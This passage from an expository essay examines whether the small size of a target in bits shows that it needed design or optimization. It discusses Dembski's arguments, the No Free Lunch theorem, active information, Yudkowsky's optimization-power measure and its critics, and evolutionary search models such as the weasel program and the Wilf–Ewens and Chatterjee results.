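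"Improbable" can also mean improbable under every natural process, selection included. Anything improbable in that sense almost certainly did not arise naturally. But an investigator can apply the word only after working out how likely selection was to produce the object, and by then the question is settled without any mention of specified complexity. Dembski (2005), in *Specification*, adopted this meaning explicitly, with a probability that takes "Darwinian and other material mechanisms" into account. Felsenstein calls the logic of that version impeccable and the result useless, since Dembski provides no way to calculate the probability. Ewert conceded the point in 2014, nine years before he and Dembski published the new edition: "Any attempt to use CSI to establish the improbability of evolution is deeply fallacious." (CSI, or complex specified information, is another name for specified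 complexity.)

Dembski calculates that the flagellum is improbable if all outcomes are equally likely, but his conclusion requires it to be improbable under any natural process. Dawes finds that the meaning of "chance" changes in the same way between the calculation and the conclusion.

The 2023 formula does not remove the difficulty, as one of Dembski's own examples shows. He contrasts the word BOAT written ten times, which he calls simple and compares to a salt crystal, with a meaningful English sentence of 40 letters, which he compares to a gene. If all 26 letters are equally likely, each string is worth 188 bits. The repeated word gets the higher score because its description, "BOAT ten times", is shorter. To avoid that result, Dembski has to say that some natural process makes repetition likely, as chemistry does in a crystal. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on knowing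 which processes were at work. The biologist Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit had argued in a critique of Dembski's earlier books that a long string with a short description is, if anything, a sign of a simple computational process.

Critics say that Dembski eliminates only the explanations he can think of. He replies that archaeologists, detectives and codebreakers also infer design and might be wrong, yet the mere possibility of an unknown natural cause does not trouble them. He thinks a sceptic should have to propose a specific alternative. Wein responds that these experts know a lot about the designers in question. Suppose archaeologists disagree about whether a chipped flint, believed to be from an ancient camp, is an arrowhead. If they learned that it actually came from Antarctica, most would decide that frost or falling rock had chipped it, even though the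 flint and the probability of nature shaping it that way might be exactly the same.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

In a second argument, Dembski grants that selection can build flagella and asks what had to be true of the world for it to succeed. He draws on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

Olle Häggström (2005) states the basic theorem in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*. Let V be a finite set of configurations and S a finite set of possible scores. A scoring function gives each configuration one score, so there are |S| to the power |V| scoring functions, where |S| and |V| are the sizes of the two sets. A search method examines configurations one at a time, never repeating one, and may use everything it has found so far to choose the next. If all scoring functions are equally likely, any event that depends only on the first k scores, such as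 finding at least one score above a certain level, has the same probability for every search method.

An example with three closed boxes shows how this works. Each box is either empty or holds a prize, so there are eight possible cases. One player always opens box A and then box B. Another opens A first, then opens B if A was empty or C if A held a prize. Each player finds at least one prize in six of the eight cases and two prizes in two of them. Choosing the next box based on what was in A gives the second player no advantage, because averaged over all eight cases, the contents of one box carry no information about the contents of another.

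The theorem applies to blind search too, so no method beats blind search on this average. Even a method that always moves towards lower scores is as good as any other at finding high ones. Wolpert and Macready concluded that searching efficiently requires knowing something about the problem and choosing a method to suit it.

Dembski applies this to evolution. He argues that blind search could never find a working organism, and that evolution is a search method, and no search method beats blind search on average. If evolution succeeded, he says, the fitness landscape must have been one that suits it, and such landscapes are extremely rare among the possible ones. He concludes that an intelligent agent must have chosen the landscape.

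### Häggström's reply

Häggström, a mathematical statistician, accepts the first step and gives figures for it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so there are roughly 10^1,800,000,000 sequences of up to that length. He thinks it reasonably safe to say that fewer than one in 10^1,000 would make a complex creature, and that the true fraction may be as small as one in 10^1,000,000. Even one in 10^1,000 is a target of more than 3,300 bits, so a blind search has no realistic chance of hitting it.

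Häggström objects to averaging over all scoring functions with equal weight, which is equivalent to giving each configuration its own random score, independently of all the others. Similarly, if all 36 results of rolling two dice are equally likely, then each die is fair and neither affects the other. Once the scores are independent, the theorem becomes almost trivial, because the scores a searcher has already seen don't help predict the next one. Häggström compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

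If real fitness were like that, a genome one letter away from a healthy person's would be no more likely to work than a random sequence. People are born with new mutations all the time, so, as Häggström remarks, we would all be dead. In fact, most one-letter changes in human DNA have no detectable effect on fitness. Real landscapes are what he calls clustered, meaning that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. A search that moves by small changes benefits from moving to a fit sequence because that sequence's neighbours are likely to be fit too.

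The average does include clustered landscapes, as a defender of Dembski could point out, but it gives them almost no weight. For 20 configurations in a row, each either fit or unfit, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible landscapes, and in only 40 of them does fitness change at most once along the row. With 3 billion letters, the share of clustered landscapes is far smaller. Häggström adds that someone who believed in the equal weights could never learn from evidence that fitness is clustered. Even if a biologist tested a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences and found nearly the same fitness within every pair, the equal weights would still imply that the fitnesses in the next pair would be unrelated.

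Dembski can still say that clustering is so improbable that someone must have arranged it. But it is improbable only under the equal weights, and Häggström sees no reason to expect nature to follow them. Similar causes usually have similar effects, in biology as elsewhere, and scientists routinely explain why in mechanistic terms. Wein attributes this pattern to the regularity of physical laws. In most of these laws, a small change in one quantity produces a small change in another, so organisms that differ slightly will mostly do about equally well.

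Wolpert himself dismissed Dembski's treatment of the theorem as "written in jello". One of Wein's objections is that the theorem cannot apply to evolution at all, because an organism's fitness depends on the other organisms around it, which evolve too. Häggström thinks this misses the main fault. Wolpert and Macready proved a version for landscapes that change over time, and Häggström sketches how to devise one for several species evolving together, but he says it would be just as irrelevant because it would rest on the same average.

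### Conservation of information

Dembski's current argument is about where a good search gets its advantage. It replaced a law he proposed in 2002, which said that natural causes can never add more than 500 bits of specified information to what was already there. Wein shows that the law only restates the 10⁻¹⁵⁰ threshold in logarithms if the bits are calculated from the true probabilities, and that it is false if they are calculated from equal weights, because the checkers program breaks it. *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (Panda's Thumb, 2026) notes that nobody has heard anything about the law for years.

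The newer version uses a quantity that Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks call active information. If blind search finds the target with probability p, and some other search finds it with probability q, then

active information = log₂(q/p).

Suppose a player has one draw to find the ace of spades in a deck spread face down. Blind search succeeds with probability p = 1/52. If a truthful friend points to the half of the deck that contains the ace, the probability rises to q = 1/26, so the hint provides log₂(2) = 1 bit of active information. For a process that always succeeds, q is 1 and the active information is log₂(1/p). A reliable method of putting a deck into one exact order therefore has 226 bits of active information, the same number that Yudkowsky's measure gives for the result.

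Dembski then asks how anyone finds a good search, a problem he calls the "search for a search" in his 2006 paper *The Conservation of Information*. Without the friend, the player has to choose between the two halves of the deck. One half gives a 1/26 chance of finding the card and the other gives none, so a player who chooses by tossing a coin has a 1/52 chance again. Picking the right half takes one bit of information, the same amount it saves in finding the card.

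More generally, if the available searches succeed with probability p on average, then at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or better, since otherwise the average would exceed p. Finding one of those better searches at random is therefore at least a log₂(q/p)-bit problem. Choosing a search at random and then running it is no more likely to succeed than searching blindly for the target.

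The mathematics is correct, and the measure has uses outside this dispute. *Conserved active information* (Chen and Díaz-Pachón, 2025), for example, extends it to track gains and losses of information across a whole search space. Dembski wants to use it to draw a conclusion about the history of life. Natural selection, he writes, "merely siphons from existing sources of information" and so cannot ultimately explain information. He restated the case at length in a 2025 monograph, which he presents in *Nature's Missing Law of Information* as a general method for tracking information.

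Not all of his supporters take this as an argument against evolution. Salvo's *The Law of Conservation of Information*, a sympathetic account, says the law does not "disprove evolution" and implies only that evolution moves existing information around. The argument for a designer adds that the information probably came from an intelligent agent, because agents are its only known source. In *Irreducible Intelligence*, a recent interview for the podcast ID the Future, Dembski names three possible ultimate sources: brute chance, information present from the start, and an intelligence that does not reduce to anything else.

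Felsenstein and Tom English, a computer scientist, wrote a joint reply to the theorem. Salvo's *Immaterial Evidence* lists English among those who had the underlying idea before Dembski. The two pointed out that the "searches" in the average include every conceivable way of moving among genotypes, and that most of these ignore fitness or even favour lower fitness. But in organisms, as soon as some genotypes leave more offspring than others, the process favours fitter ones, and nobody has to select that process from the whole collection. They also argued that physics makes fitness landscapes smoother than random ones. Forces weaken with distance and most things interact strongly with only a few others, so most genes affect each other weakly, and a change in one seldom upsets everything else.

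Reproduction and ordinary physics can therefore supply active information without an intelligent agent. The theorem shows how unlikely it is to pick a good search at random from a collection that does no better than blind search on average, but there is no evidence that such a random choice ever took place in nature. Häggström found the same weakness in the use of the No Free Lunch theorem, though here it concerns the choice of a search rather than the search itself.

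Someone may still ask why the world has regular laws at all. Wein allows the question, but he says it turns Dembski's argument into a weak form of the much older argument that a designer fixed the laws of physics to suit life. It is weak, he says, because making laws regular rather than chaotic is hardly a fine adjustment. The question is also separate from whether flagella were designed. If the laws of physics account for the landscape, a designer of those laws need not have designed any organism.

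Regular laws do not guarantee success either. Wein and Häggström both say that clustering alone does not prove that evolution can climb to complex organisms. Whether evolution can do so depends on what real landscapes are like. The intelligent-design writers raise a legitimate question here that biologists can answer only by examining actual proteins and organisms.

### What an unknown designer would do

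Proving that selection was very unlikely to produce the flagellum would not be enough to show that it had a designer. *How Not to Detect Design*, a review by Fitelson, Stephens and the philosopher Elliott Sober, argues that one cannot reject a hypothesis just because it made the observed result very improbable. In a fair lottery, any particular person is very unlikely to win, but somebody's winning is no evidence of fraud. As with Yudkowsky's bits, the evidence lies in the likelihood ratio, so one also needs the probability of a flagellum given a designer.

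Sober argues that nobody can state the probability that a designer would produce a given feature without assumptions about what the designer wanted and was able to do. A designer might well give bacteria a flagellum if it wanted them to swim, but not if it wanted them to stay put. If the designer's aims could be anything, the design hypothesis predicts nothing in particular. In the same way, a mind with unknown wishes doesn't explain a jumbled string of coin flips. People can judge the probability for watches and arrowheads because they know what watchmakers and hunters want.

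In *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, Dembski (2012) rejects this way of comparing hypotheses and says that even if it worked, it would have to presuppose his own method. He also thinks it unreasonable to demand predictions, since designers innovate and nobody can foresee an invention. But elsewhere he predicts that nature should be full of specified complexity. Dawes answers that the hypothesis was introduced to explain specified complexity, so finding more of it is not an independent test.

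Dawes is nevertheless more sympathetic to intelligent design than most of its critics. He agrees with its writers that the organization of living things needs explaining and that "it just happened" is not enough. He thinks the argument by elimination fails, but he takes two others seriously. One is inductive: whenever people have watched something with specified complexity come into being, an intelligent agent made it, so one probably made organisms too. The philosopher Kenneth Himma objects that all those agents were human, and humans did not make the first flagellum. Dawes leaves that dispute open, because John Stuart Mill thought an argument of this kind was sound. But an induction only makes its conclusion more probable. A better explanation can outweigh it, and Mill himself saw that Darwin had proposed a rival explanation.

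The other argument is that design is the best explanation available. Dawes compares design with natural selection on what each explains and how people can test it. Natural selection is a known mechanism that accounts for a wide range of facts, and more than 140 years of research had supported it when he wrote. The design hypothesis amounts to the claim that an unknown agent did something at some time for some reason. Selection is easily the better explanation by these criteria, but that conclusion depends on the evidence for selection and would be weaker for anything selection cannot explain, such as the first replicator.

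### Where Dembski and Yudkowsky part

Dembski and Yudkowsky agree that organisms lie in targets too small for blind search to find, and that whatever produced organisms was vastly better at reaching such targets. In the notation of active information, q was far greater than p. They also agree that something has to explain the difference.

Dembski adds the premise that only a mind can be the original source of that advantage. He thinks a process without a mind can only pass it on, as a computer does when its output reflects its programmer's intentions. Yudkowsky rejects this premise. He holds that natural selection is enough to make q greater than p, and that no mind has to set selection up.

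## The objection that structure matters and size does not

Wein and Häggström both left open whether real fitness landscapes allow evolution to climb to complex organisms, and the size of the target does not help to answer that. Shane Legg made the general point in his 2008 comments on *Optimization*. He wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and has a gradient leading to the target, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a deceptive one.

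### One target, three scores

Suppose the target is one particular string of 40 binary digits. There are 2⁴⁰ such strings, about 1.1 × 10¹², so specifying the target takes 40 bits. A searcher does not know the target but can submit any string and receive a score for it.

In the easiest version, the score is the number of digits that match the target. The searcher submits an arbitrary string, flips its first digit and submits it again. The searcher keeps the flip if the score rises and reverses it if the score falls. Repeating this for each digit finds the target in at most 41 evaluations.

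Now suppose the target scores one and every other string scores zero. Each failed attempt then rules out only the string that was tried. Searching in any order without repeats takes an average of 5.5 × 10¹¹ evaluations, half of 2⁴⁰. At one evaluation a second, that is about 17,000 years, compared with 41 seconds for the first score.

Legg's word "deceptive" describes a worse case. Suppose the target scores 41 and every other string scores the number of digits it has wrong. A searcher who keeps improvements moves away from the target and ends at the string with all 40 digits wrong. Only the target scores higher, and reaching it means flipping all 40 digits at once. If the searcher flips each digit with probability 1/40 on every try, this happens about once in 40⁴⁰, or 10⁶⁴, tries, so blind search would be far quicker. Yet a searcher who flipped the digits one at a time and kept every change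 that lowered the score would find the target in at most 41 evaluations. Structure helps only a search that suits it, as the No Free Lunch theorem also implies.

Yudkowsky's formula gives 40 bits to anyone who finds the string, whichever score they had to work with. Commenters found similar mismatches between bits and difficulty in less artificial problems. One, on *Measuring Optimization Power*, compared two tasks that involve writing a string of ten million bits. If all the bits have to be the same, only two strings qualify, so the formula gives 9,999,999 bits for producing one, although a program of a few lines can do it. If the bits have to form an MP3 file of a pleasant song, millions of times as many strings qualify, so the formula gives fewer bits, but the task is much harder.

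A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* compared subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that make a logical formula true. Even when a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, subtraction is trivial, while nobody knows a fast general method for satisfiability. Sometimes a larger space even takes less time to search. In certain hard problems, such as colouring the points of a network, search time first rises with problem size and then falls, a pattern that *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* calls "easy–hard–easy".

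### What Yudkowsky's reply concedes

Yudkowsky answered that his bits were not meant to measure the difficulty of a problem, which was a separate matter. Another commenter illustrated Legg's point with hills, saying that a climber who can find the highest of many peaks seems more powerful than one who can only climb a single hill. Yudkowsky replied that he was adding up a measure, not describing the space relative to one way of searching it. The neighbouring solutions that a human engineer sees are not the ones natural selection reaches by changing DNA, so one search may get stuck where another succeeds immediately.

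The deceptive score supports him, because the difficulty there depends entirely on the search method. The all-or-nothing score does not support him, because if the target is equally likely to be any string, every method that avoids repeats takes equally long on average, so the difficulty comes from the problem.

He also suggested building the search into the measure by giving most of the weight to the places a searcher looks first. Finding the 40-digit string by climbing might then be worth only about five bits, since it is one of 41 strings the climber examines. But Yudkowsky warned that anyone who adjusts the measure this way is bringing their own intelligence into the problem. Legg gave a similar answer to a commenter who wanted to transform hard spaces into easy ones before comparing them. He wrote that one can always list the possibilities from best to worst and take the first, but whoever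 made the list has already solved the problem.

Legg was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had introduced the bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind. Phil Goetz pointed out that finding the point nearest the centre of a space is equally easy for a program however large the space is and however many dimensions it has. The program's score can therefore be as high as one likes. Legg concluded that a very simple program on modest hardware could get a massive score, even though nobody would call it a powerful mind.

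He was right about that. Yudkowsky argued in defence that ignoring easy optimization leads to absurd results. For example, playing checkers would require no optimization power, now that a program can play it perfectly "as deterministically as water running downhill". This saves the definition, but it also means that an "optimization process" can be as simple as a rule for flipping digits and keeping the flips that help. A later commenter recommended using "power" for the results an observer sees and "effort" for the work a particular searcher does.

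The argument from size still holds despite this objection, because its conclusion is only that something other than blind search made the Corolla. But the number of bits predicts how long a search will take only if the search is blind. Yudkowsky accepted this for the ten-million-bit strings, saying that the string of identical bits would be harder to find than the song for someone who guessed at random and could not see how the tester worked. Nobody can therefore tell from a target's size whether natural selection could have reached it.

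### Trials and deadlines

Tim Tyler objected that if a measure ignores the number of trials, exhaustive search usually scores highest. Going through every 40-digit string always finds the target, so it scores the same 40 bits as climbing, even though it takes more than ten billion times as much work. Tyler thought the measure depended mostly on the size of the problem space and asked why Yudkowsky called it "power" and not "factor".

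A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of compressing the human genome. Someone looking for a short program that reproduces the genome could search all programs under one gigabyte or all programs under ten, and the choice probably doesn't change how hard the task is. But if every program counts equally, the same program scores 72 billion bits higher in the larger space.

The best defence came from the participant in *How to measure optimisation power* who thought that the measure already includes resources. In his example, an AI will be smashed if it produces nothing within a year, so it scores zero if its exhaustive search takes longer. Suppose each searcher for the 40-digit string has one day and can make a million evaluations a second. Climbing is certain to succeed, while exhaustive search covers 8.6 × 10¹⁰ strings and has about an 8 percent chance of success.

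A critic replied that the same method would then get one score if it ran for ten minutes and another if it ran for ten years. The defender agreed that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm alone. The measure no longer favours exhaustive search when defined this way, but applying it still requires working out what a given system can reach in the time it has. For evolution, this means working out what populations of known sizes could do in a few billion years.

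### The weasel program

Dawkins wrote a small program for *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much it matters to keep partial successes. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, strings of that length, so specifying the line takes about 133 bits.

The program starts with a random string and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It picks the copy that most resembles the line and repeats the process with that copy. Correct letters can still change, but the best copy in each generation is usually at least as good as its parent. Dawkins's runs reached the line in a few dozen generations.

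*Schrodinger's cat versus Darwin* (2009) contains a similar example, in which monkeys copy a text with mistakes instead of typing one at random. One character in its dialogue concludes only that evolution might be less improbable than "stupid probabilities" indicate. The weasel program supports no stronger conclusion. Like the card-sorting routines, it shows that a simple procedure can reach a target far too small for blind search to find.

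But the program stores the finished line and compares every copy with it. A string with ten correct letters is still gibberish, no more use to a reader than one with nine, and natural selection can only favour what is useful at the time. Dawkins himself warned that the program is misleading here, since evolution has no long-term goal. The landscape is also as easy as it could be, because each correct letter adds the same amount to the score, whatever the other letters are.

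*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) describes a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that separates the benefit of knowing the target from the benefit of keeping improvements. The time needed to find a target of N bits by exhaustive search grows as 2ᴺ. A designer who knows the structure of the target and chooses the right mutations in the right order needs about N steps. When mutations are random and the organism keeps the improvements, the time grows faster than N² but slower than N³. For 40 bits, ignoring constant factors, the designer needs 40 steps, random mutation with selection needs between 1,600 and 64,000, and exhaustive search needs about a trillion.

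### Improving many genes at once

In *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), the mathematician Herbert Wilf and the biologist Warren Ewens state the lesson of the weasel program as a theorem. They start from a common argument against Darwin. Suppose a species needs a better version of each of L genes, and one version in K is better. The chance of getting all the better versions at once is 1 in Kᴸ, so evolution would seem to need about Kᴸ trials. Wilf and Ewens object that this calculation treats a population as if it lost its improved eye gene whenever it acquired an improved liver gene.

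In their own model, a player tries to guess a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. After each round, someone tells the player which letters are right, and the player keeps those and guesses the others again. A wrong letter stays wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, so the number of wrong letters shrinks by about that factor every round. It falls to about one after

ln L / ln(K/(K − 1)) ≈ K ln L rounds.

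For 20,000 genes and K = 40, there are 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³²⁰⁴¹) possible words, but the player needs only about 390 rounds, or 414 when the smaller terms in the theorem are included.

The value of K comes from a rough estimate. A human newborn carries 100 to 200 new mutations, of which about five affect genes or the regions that regulate them. A million births a year therefore produce some five million such mutations, or 250 for each of 20,000 genes. If one in 10,000 is an improvement, each gene gets one improvement every 40 years on average. A round of guessing corresponds to a year, and in the model a population improves all its genes in about four centuries.

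Wilf and Ewens do not claim that evolution is that fast. They note that many favourable mutations disappear by chance before they can spread, and the model also leaves out the time the successful ones take to spread. They say the force of the result does not depend on the particular numbers, which is true as long as K log L is the right formula.

Whether it is the right formula depends on the assumption that each gene can improve independently. To see how much depends on this, suppose that letters come in blocks and that a block counts only when every letter in it is right. Each block then behaves like a single letter from a much larger alphabet, and the same theorem gives the number of rounds:

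| Letters that must be right together | Possibilities per block | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 414 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 600,000 |
| 10 | 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

The search time grows only logarithmically with the number of blocks, but exponentially with the size of a block. When Behe claims that major innovations need several mutations together, he is in effect claiming that the blocks are large. Wilf and Ewens assume that each block contains one letter, so their theorem cannot settle the disagreement.

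It is unrealistic to assume that mutations within a single protein are fully independent. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* (Johnston, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2023) says that mutations at distant positions can often be treated as independent, but with important exceptions. The effect of one mutation often depends on others. This dependence, called epistasis, is most common where parts of the folded protein touch. Some mutations improve what a protein does but make its fold less stable, and combining them can destroy its activity.

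### Distant targets on flat ground

Wilf and Ewens also assume that every correct letter brings an immediate advantage. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) studies populations that have to discover a new function without that advantage. Each sequence has L letters from the four-letter DNA alphabet, and mutations are rare enough that each one spreads through the population or disappears before the next arises. The target is a "broad peak", which contains every sequence that differs from a central one in at most a certain fraction of positions. Outside the peak all sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random.

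Drift through such a space is uneven. A mutation at a wrong position has one chance in three of putting in the right letter, but a mutation at a right position always makes it wrong. If a fraction d of the letters is wrong, a mutation brings the sequence closer to the centre with probability d/3 and takes it further away with probability 1 − d. The two probabilities are equal when d is 3/4, which is also the fraction of letters that typically differ between a random sequence and the centre. In a sequence of 1,000 letters with only ten wrong, the next mutation is about 300 times as likely to add an error as to correct one.

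This gives a sharp threshold. If the peak extends far enough to include sequences with three quarters of their letters wrong, the expected time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of L. If the peak is narrower, the expected time grows exponentially with L, even for a population that starts a few steps outside it. Size therefore matters again on flat ground. A peak that reaches the threshold contains a large share of all sequences, while the share in a narrower peak shrinks exponentially as L increases.

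More searching does not help much. Bacterial genes average about 1,000 letters, and a line of bacteria dividing every 20 to 30 minutes for 3.5 billion years would have had fewer than 10¹⁴ generations. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that even many populations searching in parallel will almost certainly fail to reach a distant target in polynomial time. Recombination, which mixes the genes of different individuals, speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence length, L. Having many peaks scattered at random through the space may not be enough either.

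They propose a way out that they call regeneration. Suppose some process keeps producing new starting sequences that are only k mutations from the target, where k does not increase with L. Most of these sequences will drift away, but a few will go straight to the target. With three wrong letters out of 1,000, the chance that the next three mutations repair all of them is

(3/3,000) × (2/3,000) × (1/3,000) = 1 in 4.5 billion.

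Several billion fresh starts should therefore include a success, without any selection along the way. That is far fewer than the roughly 10⁶⁰² sequences of that length. Direct routes require about (3L)ᵏ/k! starts, which is polynomial in L for any fixed k. Gene duplication could supply these starts, because a spare copy of a gene can mutate while the original goes on working. The starting points have to be close to the target, and new ones have to keep coming, because a single attempt from nearby still has an exponential expected time.

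The biologist Claus Wilke found little of value in this. In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Wilke (2014) compares the exponential result to the old creationist arguments and attributes it to the flat surroundings that the model assumes. Mathematicians can construct landscapes with almost any search time, so the only way to find out what evolution faces is to study real landscapes. Interactions between mutations can slow the climb to a peak, but in simulations by Wilke and his colleagues, some interactions sped up evolution by letting harmful mutations serve as stepping stones.

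He calls the regeneration process a tautology because it amounts to the claim that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. A population on a low peak near the target would also produce a steady supply of mutants, without gene duplication.

Wilke is right that the theorems do not show what real landscapes are like. The charge of tautology is too harsh, though, because Chatterjee and colleagues state a definite condition and propose a way to test it, which is to disable a known gene with k mutations and see how many attempts evolution needs to restore it. Chatterjee and colleagues' theorem is also consistent with Wilf and Ewens's. One of their two ways of simplifying a rugged landscape counts the whole slope below a sufficiently high summit as part of the target. In the weasel landscape that slope covers the entire space, so the population starts inside the target and only has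 to climb. The two results conflict about evolution only if one assumes that both landscapes are typical.

### Working neighbours

The biologist John Maynard Smith had described what evolution needs in 1970, without assuming a distant target. He used a word game in which a player changes one letter at a time and every step has to be a word:

WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

WORE only has to be a word to be kept, and no one has to compare it with GENE. Similarly, an intermediate protein only has to work in the organism that has it. Maynard Smith concluded that natural selection can reach new proteins only if working proteins form a network in which neighbours differ by a single change.

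As a rough rule, a working sequence must have, on average, more than one neighbour that also works. A protein of 100 amino acids has 19 possible replacements at each position, or 1,900 neighbours, so about one in 1,900 must work. That fraction applies only to the immediate surroundings of a working protein. If working proteins were clustered, it could hold even if they made up just one in 10⁵⁰ of the whole space. Johnston and colleagues describe working proteins as clusters in a vast sea of sequences that do nothing. Protein engineers rely on this clustering when they start from a protein with a little of the desired activity and improve it step by step.

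English words show how clustering can arise. There are 26⁸, or about 2 × 10¹¹, strings of eight letters. If 100,000 of them were words and were scattered at random, fewer than one word in 10,000 would differ from another word by a single letter. But LIGHTING has FIGHTING, RIGHTING and SIGHTING as neighbours, because English builds long words from common pieces. Dembski and Ewert are right that many words have no such neighbours. Proteins might be like either kind of word, and we cannot tell which from an analogy with spelling.

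Even when working sequences are connected, the path between them may pass through sequences that work less well, which selection tends to remove. Johnston and colleagues note that the best version of a protein found so far may be on a local peak, separated from better versions by a valley of worse ones. An engineer may then do better to start from a poorer version that has several routes uphill.

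### How fast selection can accumulate bits

Even where the steps exist, selection can add information only at a limited rate. The geneticist Motoo Kimura was among the first to treat natural selection as a process that gains information about the environment, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. In 1961 he derived a limit from the cost of selection, which depends on how much individuals differ in their number of offspring. According to *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022), his result and a later one by Robert Worden imply that a population cannot gain more bits per generation than this cost.

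Hledík and colleagues measure information by comparing how a population would probably evolve with selection and without it. If selection fixes n particular DNA letters that would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits, as Yudkowsky's formula would also say. They prove that

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C is the average cost in bits, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. To calculate C, one multiplies each type's share of the population by its relative fitness and by the base-2 logarithm of that fitness, and adds up the results. Suppose half the population has 10 percent more offspring than average and the other half has 10 percent fewer. The cost is then about 0.007 bits. Kimura's limit would allow only that much information per generation, while the new bound allows up to 144 bits in a sexual population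 of 10,000.

The difference comes from weak selection. Under the strongest selection, only the carriers of one new mutation reproduce, and the mutation takes over in a single generation. If it started in one individual out of 1,024, this takes ten bits of selection and gains ten bits of information. Weak selection can gain up to N bits of information for each bit of selection, because less of the selection goes into changing the route a population takes and more into changing where it ends up. In a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, weak selection maintained 88 bits of information using 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. Each site held only a small fraction of a bit on average.

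Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population with a human-sized genome and an effective size of 10,000 could in theory accumulate 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, or 600 bits per generation, at a cost of selection of 0.03. That would be enough to specify a tenth of the genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier changes. At the same cost, Kimura's limit would allow only 30,000 bits over the whole period. Even at that rate, the 800-bit DNA sequence in Felsenstein's reply to Dembski could accumulate in about 27,000 generations.

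These are upper limits, and how close a population can come to them depends on the landscape. Where the landscape is flat, every individual has the same expected number of offspring, so C is zero and selection adds no information until a mutation reaches a slope.

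## The objection that the size of a target depends on how it is measured

Legg accepted that a working car is a tiny target but denied that this made it hard to reach. Other critics question what makes it tiny, since a target has a size only under some measure. Changing the measure can enormously change the target's size in bits.

### No measure is privileged

Suppose a machine produces a number x between 0 and 1, and the target is every value above 0.999. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the target covers a thousandth of it and measures log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Suppose instead that x¹⁰⁰⁰ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For x to exceed 0.999, x¹⁰⁰⁰ has to exceed 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. That happens 63 percent of the time, so the same target measures only 0.66 bits.

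The thousandth power is a contrived example, but the same problem arises with ordinary quantities. Suppose a workshop makes metal cubes with edges of up to 10 centimetres. If every edge length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is longer than 9 centimetres is 10 percent, or 3.3 bits. If every volume is equally likely instead, the probability is 27 percent, or 1.9 bits.

Finite spaces have the problem too, because someone has to decide what counts as one possibility. For example, a ball falls through ten rows of pins, bouncing left or right at each row, and lands in one of eleven slots. If each slot counts as one possibility, every slot is a 1-in-11 target, or 3.5 bits. But if each path counts as one, the leftmost slot is a 10-bit target, since only one of the 1,024 paths leads there, and the middle slot, which 252 paths reach, is a 2-bit target.

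*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* looks for a definition of optimization that would help an observer predict what a system will do. It finds that definitions usually require a small target, even though an arbitrary system has no standard notion of size. Its discussion section adds that "the narrowness notion is often what is doing the work" when such a definition seems right.

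A reader suggested using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is, since a stronger optimizer leaves less uncertainty. The reply was that in continuous spaces, entropy also depends on how the outcome is measured. The usual formula gives log₂(L) bits for a quantity spread evenly over a range of length L. A rod equally likely to have any length up to one metre therefore has an entropy of 0 bits in metres and 6.6 bits in centimetres. A variant called relative entropy avoids this problem, but it requires choosing an underlying measure first.

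Their own proposal assigns probabilities to whole histories of a system. The probability of a state is then the total probability of the histories that pass through it. For the falling ball, this means counting paths, if each pin sends the ball left and right equally often. Anyone can test that condition by watching the pins, so whether the figure is 3.5 bits or 10 is a question of fact.

Yudkowsky's requirement that the measure describe the probabilities without optimization works in the same way. The number x has no definite target size because nobody has explained how the machine works. For the mechanic's sixty parts, equal counting gives 272 bits. A measure that reduced this to 20 bits would have to give the working arrangement 2²⁵² (about 7 × 10⁷⁵) times the weight that equal counting does. Anyone who proposes such a measure has to explain what would make loose parts so much more likely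 to form that arrangement.

"Without optimization" is harder to define. An observer who believes an optimizer is present expects it to hit the target, so the target is no longer small by the observer's own probabilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. Suppose there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route leads to the airport. A driver who turned at random would arrive once in 59,049 trips on average, so arriving takes about 16 bits of optimization. By the probabilities of a visitor who is 99 percent sure of arriving, it takes about 0.01 bits.

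*Meaning and Agency*, a post quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, calls the random driver a "rather artificial" baseline. To construct it, the visitor has to forget that the friend is trying to get somewhere but remember everything else about the city. The visitor must already know where the agent is to do this, so the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

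The argument from size still works despite this objection. One of the four researchers thinks the difficulty is smaller when the observer is unsure whether there is an optimizer, because the observer then already has a probability for the outcome without one. Someone asking whether chance produced an object is in that position, and the probability of the object arising by chance goes into the likelihood ratio.

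### Targets chosen after the fact

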